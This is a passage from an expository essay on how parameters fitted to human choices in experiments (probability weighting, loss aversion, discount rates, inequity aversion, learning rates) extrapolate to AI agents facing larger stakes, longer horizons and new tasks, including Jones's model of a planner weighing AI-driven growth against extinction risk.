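γ mainly sets how curved the probability weighting function is and d how high it is, so a larger d means more optimism about winning. The value function barely changed between small and large stakes, but the weights for large gains were lower over a wide range of probabilities, especially small ones. The students seem to have become less optimistic about their chances when more money was involved.

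Prospect theory doesn't allow for this, since it assumes that the weight of a probability does not depend on the prize. A designer who used the small-stakes weights for large gains would make the agent too optimistic, and a more accurate exponent would not fix this. The experiment can't show how λ changes, because none of its gambles mixed gains with losses.

The average also combined two groups of students. About 73% distorted probabilities in the usual way, and they accounted for all of the extra caution. The rest chose roughly by average payoff at both levels of stakes. Parameters fitted to the whole group would make an agent too cautious for some users and not cautious enough for others.

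Bouchouicha and Vieider found the same shift in probability weights in new experiments, but traced much of it to the choice of value function. They replaced the power function with a logarithm, which implies more caution as prizes grow even if the weights stay the same. The logarithm fitted the choices better than the power or exponential functions. With it, the shift in the weights disappeared in the experiment with real money, though some remained in a second experiment with much larger but hypothetical stakes. Whether the same choices are attributed to a change in probability weighting or to the curvature of the value function can therefore depend on the formula used.

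*Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes*, by Khaw, Li and Woodford, offers a third explanation: people want the highest average payoff but perceive amounts and probabilities imprecisely, and they adjust their bids to allow for this. The model accounts for how caution varies with stakes. If it is right, an agent that can calculate exactly has no reason to copy the caution, which only compensates for people's imprecision.

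### Fairness with larger sums

Stakes can also change how people respond to unfair treatment. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula, a player offered a share s of the sum rejects it when the share is worth less than the envy it causes:

s < a × (1 − 2s), which means s < a / (1 + 2a)

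A player with the average envy coefficient from Nunnari and Pozzi's meta-analysis, 0.467, rejects any offer below 24% of the sum, however large the sum is. This player would reject $2 out of $10 and $200,000 out of $1 million.

People seem to behave differently when more money is at stake. *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (Andersen et al., 2011) reports an experiment in villages in northeast India, where people played the ultimatum game for sums from 20 to 20,000 rupees. Players became less likely to reject an offer of the same percentage as the sum grew, and at the highest stakes rejections almost disappeared. An agent with an envy coefficient fitted to small sums would therefore refuse high-stakes offers that the people it represents would accept.

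### Growth and the risk of extinction

The largest stakes in this literature appear in *The A.I. Dilemma*, by the economist Charles Jones (2023). Jones models a planner who decides how long to run an AI that makes the economy grow by 10% a year but might end humanity. In the main example, the risk of extinction is 1% for each year the AI runs. The longer it runs, the richer people become if they survive.

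The planner should stop when the cost of another year's risk equals the benefit of another year's growth, which happens when

v(c) = growth rate / annual risk of extinction

Here c is yearly consumption per person, with today's level set to 1, and v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts v at about 6 in the United States today, because a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and consumption is about $40,000. With 10% growth and a 1% risk, the planner runs the AI until v reaches 10.

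How soon that happens depends on the curvature of utility. Jones uses the family of functions with constant relative risk aversion. If θ is the coefficient, utility is

u(c) = ū + c^(1 − θ) / (1 − θ)

or ū + ln(c) when θ is 1. The constant ū makes being alive better than being dead, which has a utility of zero.

With logarithmic utility, v(c) is 6 + ln(c). It reaches 10 when ln(c) is 4, so consumption has to grow 55-fold, which takes 40 years. The chance of surviving 40 years is exp(−0.4), or 67%, so the planner accepts a one-in-three chance of human extinction.

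With θ at 2, v(c) is 7c − 1. It reaches 10 after four and a half years, when consumption has grown by only 57%, and the planner accepts a 4% chance of extinction. With θ at 3, the planner accepts a 2% chance. Life becomes more valuable as people get richer, while extra consumption adds less and less, so a planner with a steeply curved function soon has little to gain from further growth.

The assumed risk matters as much as the curvature. If the risk is 2% a year instead of 1%, the ratio on the right is 5, below today's v of 6, so the planner never turns the AI on, even with logarithmic utility. Jones describes both risk figures as made up for illustration.

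In a second version of the model, the planner chooses between adopting the AI, which carries a single risk, and ordinary growth of 2% a year. Jones calculates the highest risk worth taking for three possible benefits. One is a singularity, in which consumption immediately becomes infinite.

| θ | 10% growth | Singularity | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
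| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When θ is above 1, utility has a ceiling at ū, so even infinite consumption is worth only slightly more than fast growth. When θ is 1 or less, utility has no ceiling, and the planner accepts any risk short of certain extinction in return for a singularity. Jones finds this result unappealing and notes that much of economics uses values above 1.

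Longer lives raise the acceptable risk because the ceiling does not apply to them. If the AI also halves the death rate, from 1% to 0.5% a year, a planner with θ at 2 accepts a 29% risk of extinction instead of 4.9%. Jones's planner treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. As Jones points out, many people feel that extinction is worse, which would lower all the risks the planner accepts.

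Jones did not fit θ to laboratory choices, and doing so would be dangerous. Tversky and Kahneman's exponent of 0.88 corresponds to a θ of 0.12. With that value in the first version of the model, utility eventually grows by about 8.8% for each year the AI runs, while the chance of survival falls by 1%. Average utility therefore rises without limit, and the planner never switches the AI off, even as the chance of survival approaches zero. Tversky and Kahneman never meant the exponent to describe a lifetime's consumption, but a designer could still use it that way in the formula.

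## What happens as the horizon lengthens?

Even when the stakes stay small, an agent can leave the fitted range by planning further ahead than any participant did. It then has to weigh rewards that arrive decades later. It also makes many more decisions, so small distortions in each one can add up to a large distortion overall.

### Fifty years from a yearly rate

In a meta-analysis of experiments on patience, Matousek, Havranek and Irsova (2021), in *Individual discount rates*, estimated the mean discount rate at 0.33 a year, after correcting for the tendency of unintuitive results to go unpublished. At that rate, a reward a year away has 1/1.33, or 75%, of its immediate value. The exponential and hyperbolic functions can both match this figure, but they soon separate:

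| Delay | Exponential weight | Hyperbolic weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 5 years | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| 10 years | 0.06 | 0.23 |
| 50 years | 0.0000006 | 0.06 |
| 100 years | 0.0000000000004 | 0.03 |

The promise of $1 million in 50 years is worth 64 cents today under the exponential function and about $57,000 under the hyperbolic one. An agent with the exponential function would not spend a dollar now to prevent a loss of $1 million in 50 years. As with utility functions, data from the fitted range provide little evidence about which form is right outside it, and it is impractical to run experiments in which participants wait 50 years for their money.

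Averaging people's discount rates also understates the weight they give, on average, to distant rewards. Suppose one person discounts exponentially at 5% a year and another at 61%, for a mean rate of 33%. The first person gives a reward 50 years away a weight of 0.087, and the second gives it almost none. The average of their weights is 0.044, about 68,000 times the weight that the mean rate implies. An agent that used the mean rate to serve both people would therefore ignore distant outcomes that one of them cares about.

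The rate also depends on what people are waiting for. Matousek and colleagues found that people tend to be less patient about health than about money, and more patient when the choice is framed negatively. Laboratory and field experiments gave systematically different rates, as did students and broader population samples. A rate fitted to students' choices about money is therefore a doubtful guide to public health decisions, even over a single year.

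### A total without a limit

Agents that plan ahead usually add up all their future rewards, each multiplied by its discount weight. Suppose an agent earns one unit of reward every year forever. With the exponential function, the total is

1 + 1/1.33 + 1/1.33² + … = 4.03

The hyperbolic total has no limit. This is easiest to see when k is 1, which gives

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6 + 1/7 + 1/8 + …

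The terms 1/3 and 1/4 add up to more than 1/2, because each is at least 1/4. So do the next four terms, which are each at least 1/8, and the next eight, which are each at least 1/16. Since there is always another such group, the sum eventually passes any number. Other values of k give the same result, because the distant terms are close to 1/(kt) and shrink just as slowly.

If two plans both have infinite total reward, the agent cannot use the totals to choose between them. Earning two units a year forever is better than earning one, but both add up to infinity. The maximization problem is therefore ill-posed, even though each reward is finite.

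However, the discounted total grows very slowly. With k at 0.33, one unit of reward a year adds up to about 9 after 50 years, 18 after a thousand years and 39 after a million. The total is finite for an agent with a fixed end date, but the designer has to choose that date, and the best plan may depend on it.

*General Discounting versus Average Reward* gives the example of an agent that maximizes its average reward without discounting. The best time for this agent to switch to a rewarding action gets later as the horizon grows. With an infinite horizon it never switches, so it earns nothing, although it could have achieved an average reward arbitrarily close to 1.

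### How reinforcement learning avoids the problem

Reinforcement learning researchers have found several ways to keep the total finite. The simplest is to use only tasks that end. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) does this for an agent that combines many exponential value estimates into a hyperbolic one. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) makes the same restriction, because excluding every discount function with an infinite sum would exclude the standard hyperbola.

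Another solution is a steeper hyperbola. Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, studied a family with an extra exponent, b:

weight = 1 / (1 + ct)^b

They proved that the total is well defined if rewards have an upper limit and b is above 1. The total is infinite if rewards have a lower limit above zero, as in the example of one unit a year, and b is 1 or less. The standard hyperbola has a b of exactly 1, the highest value at which such rewards give an infinite total.

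Moving slightly past the boundary makes the total finite but leaves it very sensitive to b. Suppose c is adjusted for each b so that a reward a year away keeps 75% of its value. At ten years, a b of 1.01 gives a weight of 0.23 and a b of 1.1 gives 0.22, a difference that would be hard to detect in an experiment. But an endless stream of one unit a year is worth about 300 when b is 1.01 and 34 when b is 1.1. Even with b at 1.1, more than half of the total comes from rewards over a thousand years away.

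Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, propose making the tail exponential instead. Their method caps the share of its weight that a reward keeps from one step to the next. Under the hyperbola with k at 0.33, this share is 75% in the first year, reaches about 98% by year 50, and continues to rise toward 100%. If a designer caps the share at its year-50 level, the weight falls by about 1.9% a year from then on, and the endless stream is worth 12. If the designer caps it at its year-1,000 level, the stream is worth 21. Both versions match the original hyperbola for the first 50 years, so people's choices over delays shorter than that give no reason to prefer either one.

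A discount function can also represent the risk that a promised reward never arrives. Fedus and colleagues build on a result by Sozou, who showed that exponential discounting is right when the risk is constant and its size is known, and hyperbolic discounting when there is a particular kind of uncertainty about its size. They tested this in a simulation where longer paths led to larger rewards but exposed the agent to more danger. With the hyperbolic discounting parameter k at its correct value of 0.05, the average squared error in the agent's estimates of path values was 0.002. Doubling k raised the error to 0.493, and halving it raised the error to 0.814.

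If a person's impatience reflects such a risk, their discount rate depends on how risky their environment was when they learned it. An agent using the same k in a safer environment would be too impatient. An agent that already calculates the chance of failure and then discounts at the human rate would count the risk twice, much as Chen's agent could count the danger of ruin twice.

### Plans that the agent later abandons

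Hyperbolic discounting can also make an agent abandon its own plans. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* uses an example with rewards of −1 for buying, −16 for exercising, 30 for enjoying the result and 0 for going home. With k at 1 and one step between events, the whole plan looks worthwhile at the start:

−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

Once the agent has paid 1, exercising is immediate and the enjoyment is one step away. Continuing is now worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the agent goes home without receiving anything for its payment.

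Economists call an agent naive if it does not foresee that it will change its mind. A sophisticated agent foresees this and would not pay. A precommitted agent can bind itself to its original plan, so it pays, exercises and enjoys the result. All three have the same discount function and k, so a designer cannot tell from the fitted parameter which one to build.

Moghimi and colleagues held the agent to its original objective. They criticize Fedus and colleagues' agent for using one policy at all times, as if every moment were the start. In a comparison of two hyperbolically discounting versions on 50 Atari games, the one that kept to its original objective did better in 39, with a median improvement of 18%.

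That result favours consistent planning but is not evidence for copying human impatience. Fedus and colleagues had found that training their agent on many horizons at once improved its scores, and that with that training, acting on hyperbolic rather than exponential values made no significant difference.

The effect of the discount function also depends on risk aversion. Moghimi and colleagues built a small grid with six targets, each at a different distance and offering a different gamble. They combined two discount functions with three levels of risk aversion, and each of the six combinations had a different best target. Switching from exponential to hyperbolic discounting made the risk-neutral agent choose a nearer target but both risk-averse agents choose a more distant one. A designer therefore needs to know an agent's risk aversion to predict whether a wrong discount function will make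 it too hasty or too patient.

### Seconds, days and weeks

A person's rate of impatience might still be the same over any delay. Lukinova, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Time preferences are reliable across time-horizons and verbal versus experiential tasks*, tested this with 63 students in Shanghai. On each trial, a student could take 4 coins immediately or a different number, up to 10, after a delay. The delays ranged from 3 to 64 seconds in one task and from 3 to 64 days in another. Students sat through the delays in seconds. For the delays in days, the experimenters drew one choice at random and sent the payment when it was due.

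Students who were impatient over seconds also tended to be impatient over days. The correlation between their ranks in the two tasks was 0.54, with a 95% interval from 0.30 to 0.73. But the median discount rate k was about 72,000 times higher in the seconds task, at 2,549 per day compared with 0.036 per day in the days task. Coins were worth more in the days task, and people discount large rewards less steeply, but a rough correction for this only halves the ratio.

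A reward lost half its value after about 34 seconds in one task and 28 days in the other. An agent with the rate from the seconds task would value $100 due in 30 days at about a tenth of a cent, while one with the rate from the days task would value it at $48. Even the second rate becomes extreme over a year, reducing $100 to $7, compared with $75 at the mean rate in Matousek and colleagues' meta-analysis.

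The students might have looked only at the numbers and ignored the units. Lukinova and colleagues checked this with a separate group of 16, who did one task with delays in days and another with delays in weeks. The correlation between the two tasks was 0.92 for the 14 people whose choices they could analyse. These people treated seven days much like one week, so the discount rate carried over fairly well. This gives some support for extrapolating from days to weeks, though the group was small and the scale differed only sevenfold.

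Lukinova and colleagues think that people judge a delay against the other delays on offer, which would be a form of range adaptation. In support of this, students were more willing to wait during the first few trials of a seconds task, as if a few seconds still seemed short next to the days they had just been considering. Watching a clock is also a burden in itself, whereas people waiting for a payment next month can do other things. Both explanations imply that k partly reflects the task.

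Lukinova and Erlich (2026), in *Willingness to wait covaries with endogenous variation in cortisol*, later tested the same 41 working adults over seconds, days and weeks. The correlation between their discount rates over seconds and over days was 0.46, similar to the earlier result.

Other researchers have found no stable ranking of people by impatience when they compare experienced delays with imagined ones. In *Dissociating the relationship between time perception and decisions to delay gratification*, George, Moll and colleagues (2026) gave 226 people a task with real waits of up to 16 seconds and a survey about hypothetical rewards. The correlation between the two measures of impatience was −0.05, and the data ruled out any correlation stronger than 0.20 in either direction. The task with real waits also did not predict how patient people said they were about money, health and effort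 in daily life, and the survey predicted only their answers about money.

Patt, Hunsberger and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal discounting when outcomes are experienced in the moment*, likewise found no correlation between how 44 students behaved when waiting up to 25 seconds to see a photograph and their hypothetical choices about money. In *Vicarious Trial-and-Error Is Enhanced During Deliberation in Human Virtual Navigation* (2021), survey answers about money and food did not predict how long people would wait for videos or food.

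The type of reward may explain the disagreement. Lukinova and colleagues paid real money in both tasks and used the same numbers of coins, whereas Patt and colleagues compared photographs with imaginary money. Patt and colleagues suggest that it matters whether people can enjoy the reward immediately. If so, a person's rank carries over to longer delays only when the rest of the choice is similar, and an agent that plans for decades will rarely face such choices.

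### One bet or a thousand

A longer horizon also brings more gambles, and an agent has to decide whether to judge them one at a time or together. Consider an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. With Tversky and Kahneman's exponent of 0.88 and loss-aversion coefficient of 2.25, the gain has a value of 106 and the loss a value of −129, so the agent refuses the gamble with or without probability weighting.

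As with the $110 bet, these refusals add up. Over 1,000 independent offers, the agent gives up an expected $50,000, even though accepting them all would carry less than a one in a trillion trillion chance of a net loss.

Under the same formula, the agent accepts as few as two of these bets if it judges them together. The pair offers a 25% chance of winning $400, a 50% chance of winning $100 and a 25% chance of losing $200. With the median parameters, including probability weighting, the gains have a value of 72.6 and the loss a value of −69.9. Whether the agent refuses the bets therefore depends on whether it judges them separately or together, which λ does not determine.

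The economist Paul Samuelson offered this bet to a colleague in the early 1960s. The colleague refused a single bet but said he would accept a series of a hundred. Samuelson objected that this was inconsistent. Suppose a person would refuse the bet at any level of wealth they might reach during the series. After 99 bets they would refuse the hundredth, so they would prefer a series of 99 to a series of 100. By the same reasoning, they would prefer 98 to 99, and so on down to none.

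The proof is correct, but its premise is strong, much like the premise of Rabin's theorem. A person with logarithmic utility over total wealth refuses this bet only if they own less than $200, so Samuelson's argument doesn't apply to anyone richer with that utility. It also doesn't apply to a loss-averse person who measures gains and losses from the start of the series. Once they are $5,000 ahead, losing $100 only makes a gain smaller, so they accept the next bet. The premise holds for an agent that resets its reference point before every offer, and this agent forgoes the $50,000.

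People behave somewhat like the agent that resets. *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice* (Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues, 2021) notes that earlier experiments found people took more risk when they saw the results less often. Economists explain this by myopic loss aversion, the combination of loss aversion with frequent evaluation, since people see more losses when they check more often.

How often a loss-averse agent checks an investment can determine whether it accepts it. Suppose the investment's return averages 6% a year with a standard deviation of 20%, and returns in different periods are independent and normally distributed. An agent with a λ of 2.25 and no other curvature accepts the investment if its average gain, counting losses as zero, is at least 2.25 times its average loss, counting gains as zero. This ratio is about 1.05 over a single trading day and reaches 2.25 after about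 14 months. The agent would therefore refuse the investment if it judged each day separately, but accept it if it looked only every two years.

Laboratory participants usually judge one gamble every few seconds, whereas an automated trader might evaluate its position a thousand times a second. Before using a loss-aversion coefficient, a designer needs to know what time scale it applies to, as with a discount rate, but researchers rarely report this.

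### A gambler who never stops

Loss aversion makes an agent refuse good bets, but probability weighting can make it repeatedly accept bad ones. Ebert and Strack (2015), in *Until the Bitter End*, proved that a naive agent whose preferences follow cumulative prospect theory never stops gambling if it has enough strategies to choose from, even if it loses money on average at every moment.

The agent is attracted to small gambles with a high chance of a little loss and a low chance of a much larger gain. It can create one from ordinary coin flips. Suppose each fair flip wins or loses $1, and the agent plans to stop when it is $1 down or $49 up. It has a 2% chance of reaching $49 first. With the median parameters, that chance gets a weight of 0.081 and the 98% chance of losing $1 gets a weight of 0.915. The plan's value is

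0.081 × 49^0.88 − 2.25 × 0.915 × 1^0.88 ≈ 0.43

This is positive, so the agent starts to play, although it would refuse a single flip. It will probably soon be $1 down, the point at which it planned to stop. But a naive agent reconsiders at that point, and if it measures gains and losses from its new wealth, the same plan looks as attractive as before. So it keeps playing, and does the same after the next loss.

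Ebert and Strack's more general theorem applies to wealth that changes continuously, as in many models of financial markets, regardless of where the agent's reference point lies or how it moves. For technical reasons the main theorem does not cover the power value function, but Ebert and Strack obtain similar results for it separately. In their model, an agent in a casino plays until it is bankrupt, and an agent that can invest profitably in a project whose value tends to fall waits forever and gets nothing.

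Expected-utility theory does not have this problem. A risk-averse agent with an ordinary utility function immediately stops any fair or unfavourable gamble. Ebert and Strack show that even an extremely risk-loving agent stops if average losses are large enough and variation is small enough.

The proof requires probability weighting to be strong relative to loss aversion. Commonly used versions of prospect theory meet this condition, and with Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates the chance of the larger prize can be as high as 7.2%. The agent also has to be naive and have access to small gambles with a low enough chance of the larger prize. In a model by the economist Nicholas Barberis, a casino offers only five even bets. Near the end, the agent has too few bets left to combine into such a gamble, so it may stop. But when Ebert and Strack replaced the even bets with bets on a single number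 in roulette, an agent with the 1992 estimates never stopped, however long the game lasted. An agent that is better at finding strategies is more likely to find one that keeps it playing.

Making the agent sophisticated changes its behaviour but does not necessarily improve it. *General Stopping Behaviors of Naive and Non-Committed Sophisticated Agents* (2017) describes cases in which the naive agent wants to continue forever. The sophisticated agent foresees this and stops immediately, giving up the plan it would have liked to follow. A different weighting function that makes very good outcomes seem less likely than they are can lead even the naive agent to stop, but it does not have the shape Tversky and Kahneman fitted to people's choices.

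Henderson, Hobson and Tse (2017), in *Randomized strategies and prospect theory in a dynamic context*, replied that Ebert and Strack's agent could use only non-random strategies. If the agent can also randomize, for example by tossing a coin to decide whether to leave, it may stop voluntarily. *Optimal exit strategies of CPT gamblers in unfair gambles* (2026) notes that under prospect theory such a coin toss can be better than any of the plans it chooses between, because the agent weights the probabilities of the combined outcomes. The agent's most attractive plan may therefore include some chance of leaving now. Under expected-utility theory, the coin toss is never better than the best of those plans.

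The reply weakens the claim that prospect theory must predict endless gambling. It is less reassuring to a designer, because Henderson and colleagues showed only that randomization can restore stopping. Whether the agent stops depends on whether its designer allowed random strategies. No experiment on single gambles would have suggested this dependence.

### When people stop

Heimer and colleagues compared the plans of about 190,000 traders with what they later did. The traders used an online brokerage that required a limit on gains and a limit on losses for every new position. Most set the loss limit closer than the gain limit, so they planned to leave after a small loss and stay for a larger gain. They then did the reverse, moving the loss limit further away when a position lost money and often selling before the gain limit when it made money.

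Two experiments with 940 participants both found that people's plans for when to stop a series of fair, even gambles differed from what they did. More than 80% of the plans were to stop sooner after losses than after gains, and the average participant set a gain limit 3.81 times as large as the loss limit. But once they were playing, participants were more likely to stop after winning than after losing.

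People do stop, but these findings do not refute Ebert and Strack's theorem. The experiments offered a limited number of even gambles, so participants had few ways to build the kind of gamble that keeps the naive agent playing. The traders had more freedom, but a trader who closes one position can still keep trading. The pattern is close to what prospect theory predicts for a short game. *When to Quit Gambling, if You Must!* (2021) shows that, under common assumptions about probability weighting, a naive agent with one round left stops if it is ahead and continues if it is behind. Heimer and colleagues also found that prospect theory explained their results better than the other models they compared.

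The theory therefore works well in a game with a few rounds but makes an extreme prediction in a game with no end. A designer who tested an agent only in short games would see it stop at plausible moments and might not suspect that it would play until bankruptcy in a longer game.

Participants were more willing to start gambling if the experimenters guaranteed to enforce their limits, which suggests that many expected to break them. A reminder of the limits made people just as willing to start, but most then departed from their plans. Heimer and colleagues conclude that the original plans are the better guide to what is good for people. In their simulations, the outcome for a typical naive participant, who expected to follow the plan but did not, was as bad as a sure loss of more than 110% of the stake in a single gamble.

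An agent built to serve these participants would have to follow either their plans or their later choices. One set of prospect-theory parameters can produce both, so fitting the parameters more precisely would not determine which the agent should follow.

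## Do the parameters carry over to new tasks and new kinds of option?

Even when the stakes are small and the delays short, an agent can leave the fitted range by facing a kind of choice that the experiment did not contain. Researchers can test this sort of extrapolation without large payments or long waits by giving the same people several tasks, fitting parameters to each task and comparing the results. In most of these tests, a person's parameters change a great deal from task to task. Formulas do better at predicting how whole groups will answer new questions of a familiar kind.

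### The same people in three learning games

In *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context*, Eckstein, Master and colleagues (2022) had 291 people aged 8 to 30 play three computer games in one session. They analysed the 247 who performed well enough in all three. In the butterfly game, players saw four butterflies and learned which of two flowers each one preferred. A correct guess earned a point 70% of the time and a wrong guess 30% of the time. In the box game, one box held a gold coin on 75% of tries and the other was always empty, but the boxes swapped roles without warning. In the picture game, players learned which of three buttons went with each picture, and the correct button always earned a point.

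The researchers described learning with a standard formula:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 for a reward and 0 for no reward. People may learn at different speeds from rewards and failures, so there are two learning rates. A learning rate describes how people learn, not what they want. But researchers fit it to choices in the same way as loss aversion, so it is a fair test of whether a fitted number belongs to the person. Eckstein and colleagues also estimated forgetting and decision noise, which is the inverse of β in the usual noise term. The averages were:

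| Parameter | Butterflies | Boxes | Pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate after a reward | 0.22 | 0.77 | 0.07 |
| Learning rate after a failure | Set to 0 | 0.62 | 0.03 |
| Decision noise | 0.095 | 0.33 | On a different scale |
| Forgetting | 0.056 | Not in the formula | 0.19 |

The parameters varied more between games than between people playing the same game. If a player puts the chance of a reward at 70% and then gets nothing, the average learning rate from the box game lowers that estimate to 27%, but the average rate from the picture game lowers it only to 68%.

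Some of these differences are sensible adaptations. The boxes kept swapping, so players needed to learn quickly from recent results. Other differences may come from the formulas. The picture game's formula has a separate working-memory component, which seems to account for some of the learning that is captured by the learning rate in the butterfly formula.

People might keep the same ranking on a parameter even if its values change between games. Eckstein and colleagues tested this by predicting each person's parameter in one game from the same parameter in another, adjusting for age. For decision noise, the coefficient was 0.28 between butterflies and boxes, so a player one standard deviation noisier in one game was on average 0.28 standard deviations noisier in the other. It was 0.19 between butterflies and pictures, and close to zero between boxes and pictures. The learning rate after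 a reward also carried over a little, with coefficients of 0.13, 0.23 and −0.07 for the same pairs. Forgetting did not carry over detectably. The coefficient for the learning rate after a failure was −0.12, so players who learned quickly from failures in one game may have learned slightly more slowly from them in the other.

Imprecise estimates cannot explain most of the disagreement between games. Eckstein and colleagues simulated players who used identical parameters in every game, then fitted the formulas to the simulated choices. The agreement between the resulting estimates is the ceiling, the most that the method could find if parameters carried over perfectly. Real players were significantly below the ceiling in most comparisons. The two exceptions were the learning rate after a reward between butterflies and boxes, and decision noise between butterflies and pictures.

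Parameters carried over only between games with enough in common. The butterfly game shares several features with each of the other two games. The box and picture games share few features with each other, and no parameters carried over between them. Three games are a weak basis for a general rule, but the result is discouraging for a designer whose agent will face choices unlike those in any of the games.

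The learning rate after a failure shows why no single value would suit every task. In the picture game, a failure always means the choice was wrong. In the box game, the correct box is empty a quarter of the time, so a single failure is only weak evidence of a wrong choice. Players who learned faster from failures did better at the picture game and worse at the box game.

The parameters did relate to behaviour in the same way in the butterfly game and the box game. In both, players who often repeated a rewarded choice had a higher learning rate after rewards. Each parameter value therefore describes reasonably well what people did in one game, but people behaved differently in different games.

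### One person's attitude to risk

Risk aversion might be more stable than a learning rate, since people often describe themselves as cautious or bold. In *The risk elicitation puzzle*, Pedroni, Frey and colleagues (2017) measured it in 1,507 people in Basel and Berlin, using six tasks with real money. Some of the tasks were lists of written gambles, including a version of Holt and Laury's. In another, participants earned money each time they pumped up a balloon on a screen, but lost it if the balloon burst. In a card game, they turned over cards one at a time until they chose to stop or hit a card that cost them money.

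Nobody counted as risk-seeking in the balloon task, but 79% did in the card game. The order of participants from most to least cautious was only slightly more stable, with correlations between tasks ranging from 0.06 to 0.34, where 1 would mean an identical order. Correcting for measurement error hardly changed the results, and neither did accounting for how well people understood probabilities.

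Pedroni and colleagues then fitted cumulative prospect theory to three of the tasks to see whether its parameters were more stable than the choices. The median loss-aversion coefficient was 1.36 in one set of written gambles, 1.64 in another and 0.43 in the card game. The exponent of the value function also changed, from 0.62 and 0.86 in the written gambles to 0.10 in the card game. A person's parameters in one task barely predicted their parameters in another, with correlations of about 0.12 at most.

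With the medians from the written gambles in its value function, an agent would need a possible gain of $164 or $178 to accept an even chance of losing $100. With the medians from the card game, it would accept for a possible gain of two cents. The medians do not describe any one participant, but a designer who used them would get one of these agents.

*The risk elicitation puzzle* compared very different tasks, and similar ones would probably agree better. But *The risk elicitation puzzle revisited* found much the same problem with four widely used tasks and 198 participants. Each choice implied a range for the participant's coefficient of relative risk aversion, and two tasks agreed if their ranges overlapped. On average, fewer than half of the pairs of tasks agreed. The variation looked much like what the researchers got by drawing each task's answer at random from the whole group's choices.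 Low stakes don't seem to explain the inconsistency, since *On the role of monetary incentives in risk preference elicitation experiments* reports that paying people according to their choices did not make them more consistent across four tasks.

There may still be a general attitude to risk that these tasks measure badly. Pedroni and colleagues found that all the correlations between tasks were positive, and they note that people's self-reports of risk-taking agree with one another much better than the tasks do. But a designer can't get a value of λ to put into a formula from a statement such as "I usually avoid risks".

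### Fairness in four games

Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2006), in *A Within-Subject Analysis of Other-Regarding Preferences*, ran a similar test of Fehr and Schmidt's formula for inequity aversion. They had 72 people play four games and analysed the 61 whose answers gave usable estimates. They calculated each person's envy coefficient from the lowest offer that person would accept in the ultimatum game. They measured guilt with a version of the dictator game, based on how much of $20 a person would give up to have the same payoff as a passive partner.

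The formula then predicts behavior in the other games. In one of them, two players each received $10 and could put some of it into a shared pot. Every dollar in the pot paid 70 cents to each player, so contributing a dollar cost the contributor 30 cents and gave the partner 70 cents. For a player who is ahead, this narrows the gap by a dollar, which is worth b dollars to that player, where b is the guilt coefficient. A player who is behind loses money and falls further behind. Anyone with a b below 0.3 should therefore contribute nothing.

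The formula predicted that the 20 people with a b below 0.3 would contribute nothing, but 13 of them (65%) contributed something. Of the other 41 people, 31 (76%) contributed something, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The total number who contributed nothing, 17, was close to the predicted 20, but only 7 of those 17 had a b below 0.3.

The guilt coefficient did help to predict individual choices in a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which one player moves first. If the first player cooperates, the second can also cooperate, which gives both $14, or defect, which gives the second player $17 and the first $7. Defecting opens a gap of $10, so the second player should cooperate if

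14 > 17 − 10b, which means b > 0.3

In the experiment, 46% of the people with a b above 0.3 cooperated, compared with 20% of those below. The formula was less accurate for the group as a whole. It predicted 20 defections, and there were 38.

In the published version of their paper, Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2011) kept the general conclusion that inequity aversion predicts the behavior of groups better than that of individuals. So a designer might use inequity-aversion coefficients to estimate how many people will contribute to a shared project, but they are a much weaker basis for an agent acting for one person.

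### When a formula does carry over

The best evidence for transfer also concerns groups. In the comparison by Andrews and colleagues, prospect theory carried over to new groups of participants more reliably than a random forest did. They call a method's average error on a new group its transfer error, and divide it by the lowest error that any of the methods achieved when fitted directly to that group. A ratio of 1 means that the old group's parameters predicted the new group's choices as well as the best direct fit.

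There are 1,892 (44 × 43) ways to choose one of the 44 groups for fitting and another for testing. For prospect theory, the middle 90% of the results ranged from 1.02 to 2.62. The random forest's best results were equally good but its worst were much worse, even though prospect theory's errors within a single group were 6% larger on average.

The formula helped most when the original gambles had little variety. Three of the groups had seen only one pair of prizes, with different probabilities. When Andrews and colleagues fitted the methods to one of these groups, the random forest's error on a new group was on average about 5.5 times prospect theory's. When they fitted them to one of the other groups, it was about 1.4 times prospect theory's. The gap also narrowed when they fitted the methods to three groups at once.

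Andrews and colleagues turned these results into a forecast interval, a range that should contain the error for the next group. The range from 1.02 to 2.62 covers 90% of the past results, but the next group played no part in setting it, so the guarantee is weaker:

2 × 0.95 × 43 / 45 − 1 = 0.816

Prospect theory's error on a new group therefore has at least an 81% chance of falling inside the range. This holds even if prospect theory is wrong, as long as the new group and its gambles are drawn from the same population of experiments as the old ones.

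They also worked out what happens if the new experiment comes from a different population than the past ones. Suppose any experiment could be up to Γ times more likely, or less likely, in the new population than in the old one. After reweighting the past errors to allow for this, the 45 in the guarantee becomes 44 + Γ². With a Γ of 3, the guarantee falls from 81% to 54%, and with a Γ of 7 there is no guarantee. If an agent meets an option that no past experiment could have contained, no finite Γ is large enough.

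Andrews and colleagues note that predictions about a new policy break this assumption, because the world after the change is unlike the world before it. But a researcher with records of many earlier policy changes, each with a prediction and an outcome, could treat each change as one case and forecast the error for the next. A designer could do the same with an agent's earlier moves to new tasks or new kinds of option, if there had been enough of them and somebody had checked how each turned out.

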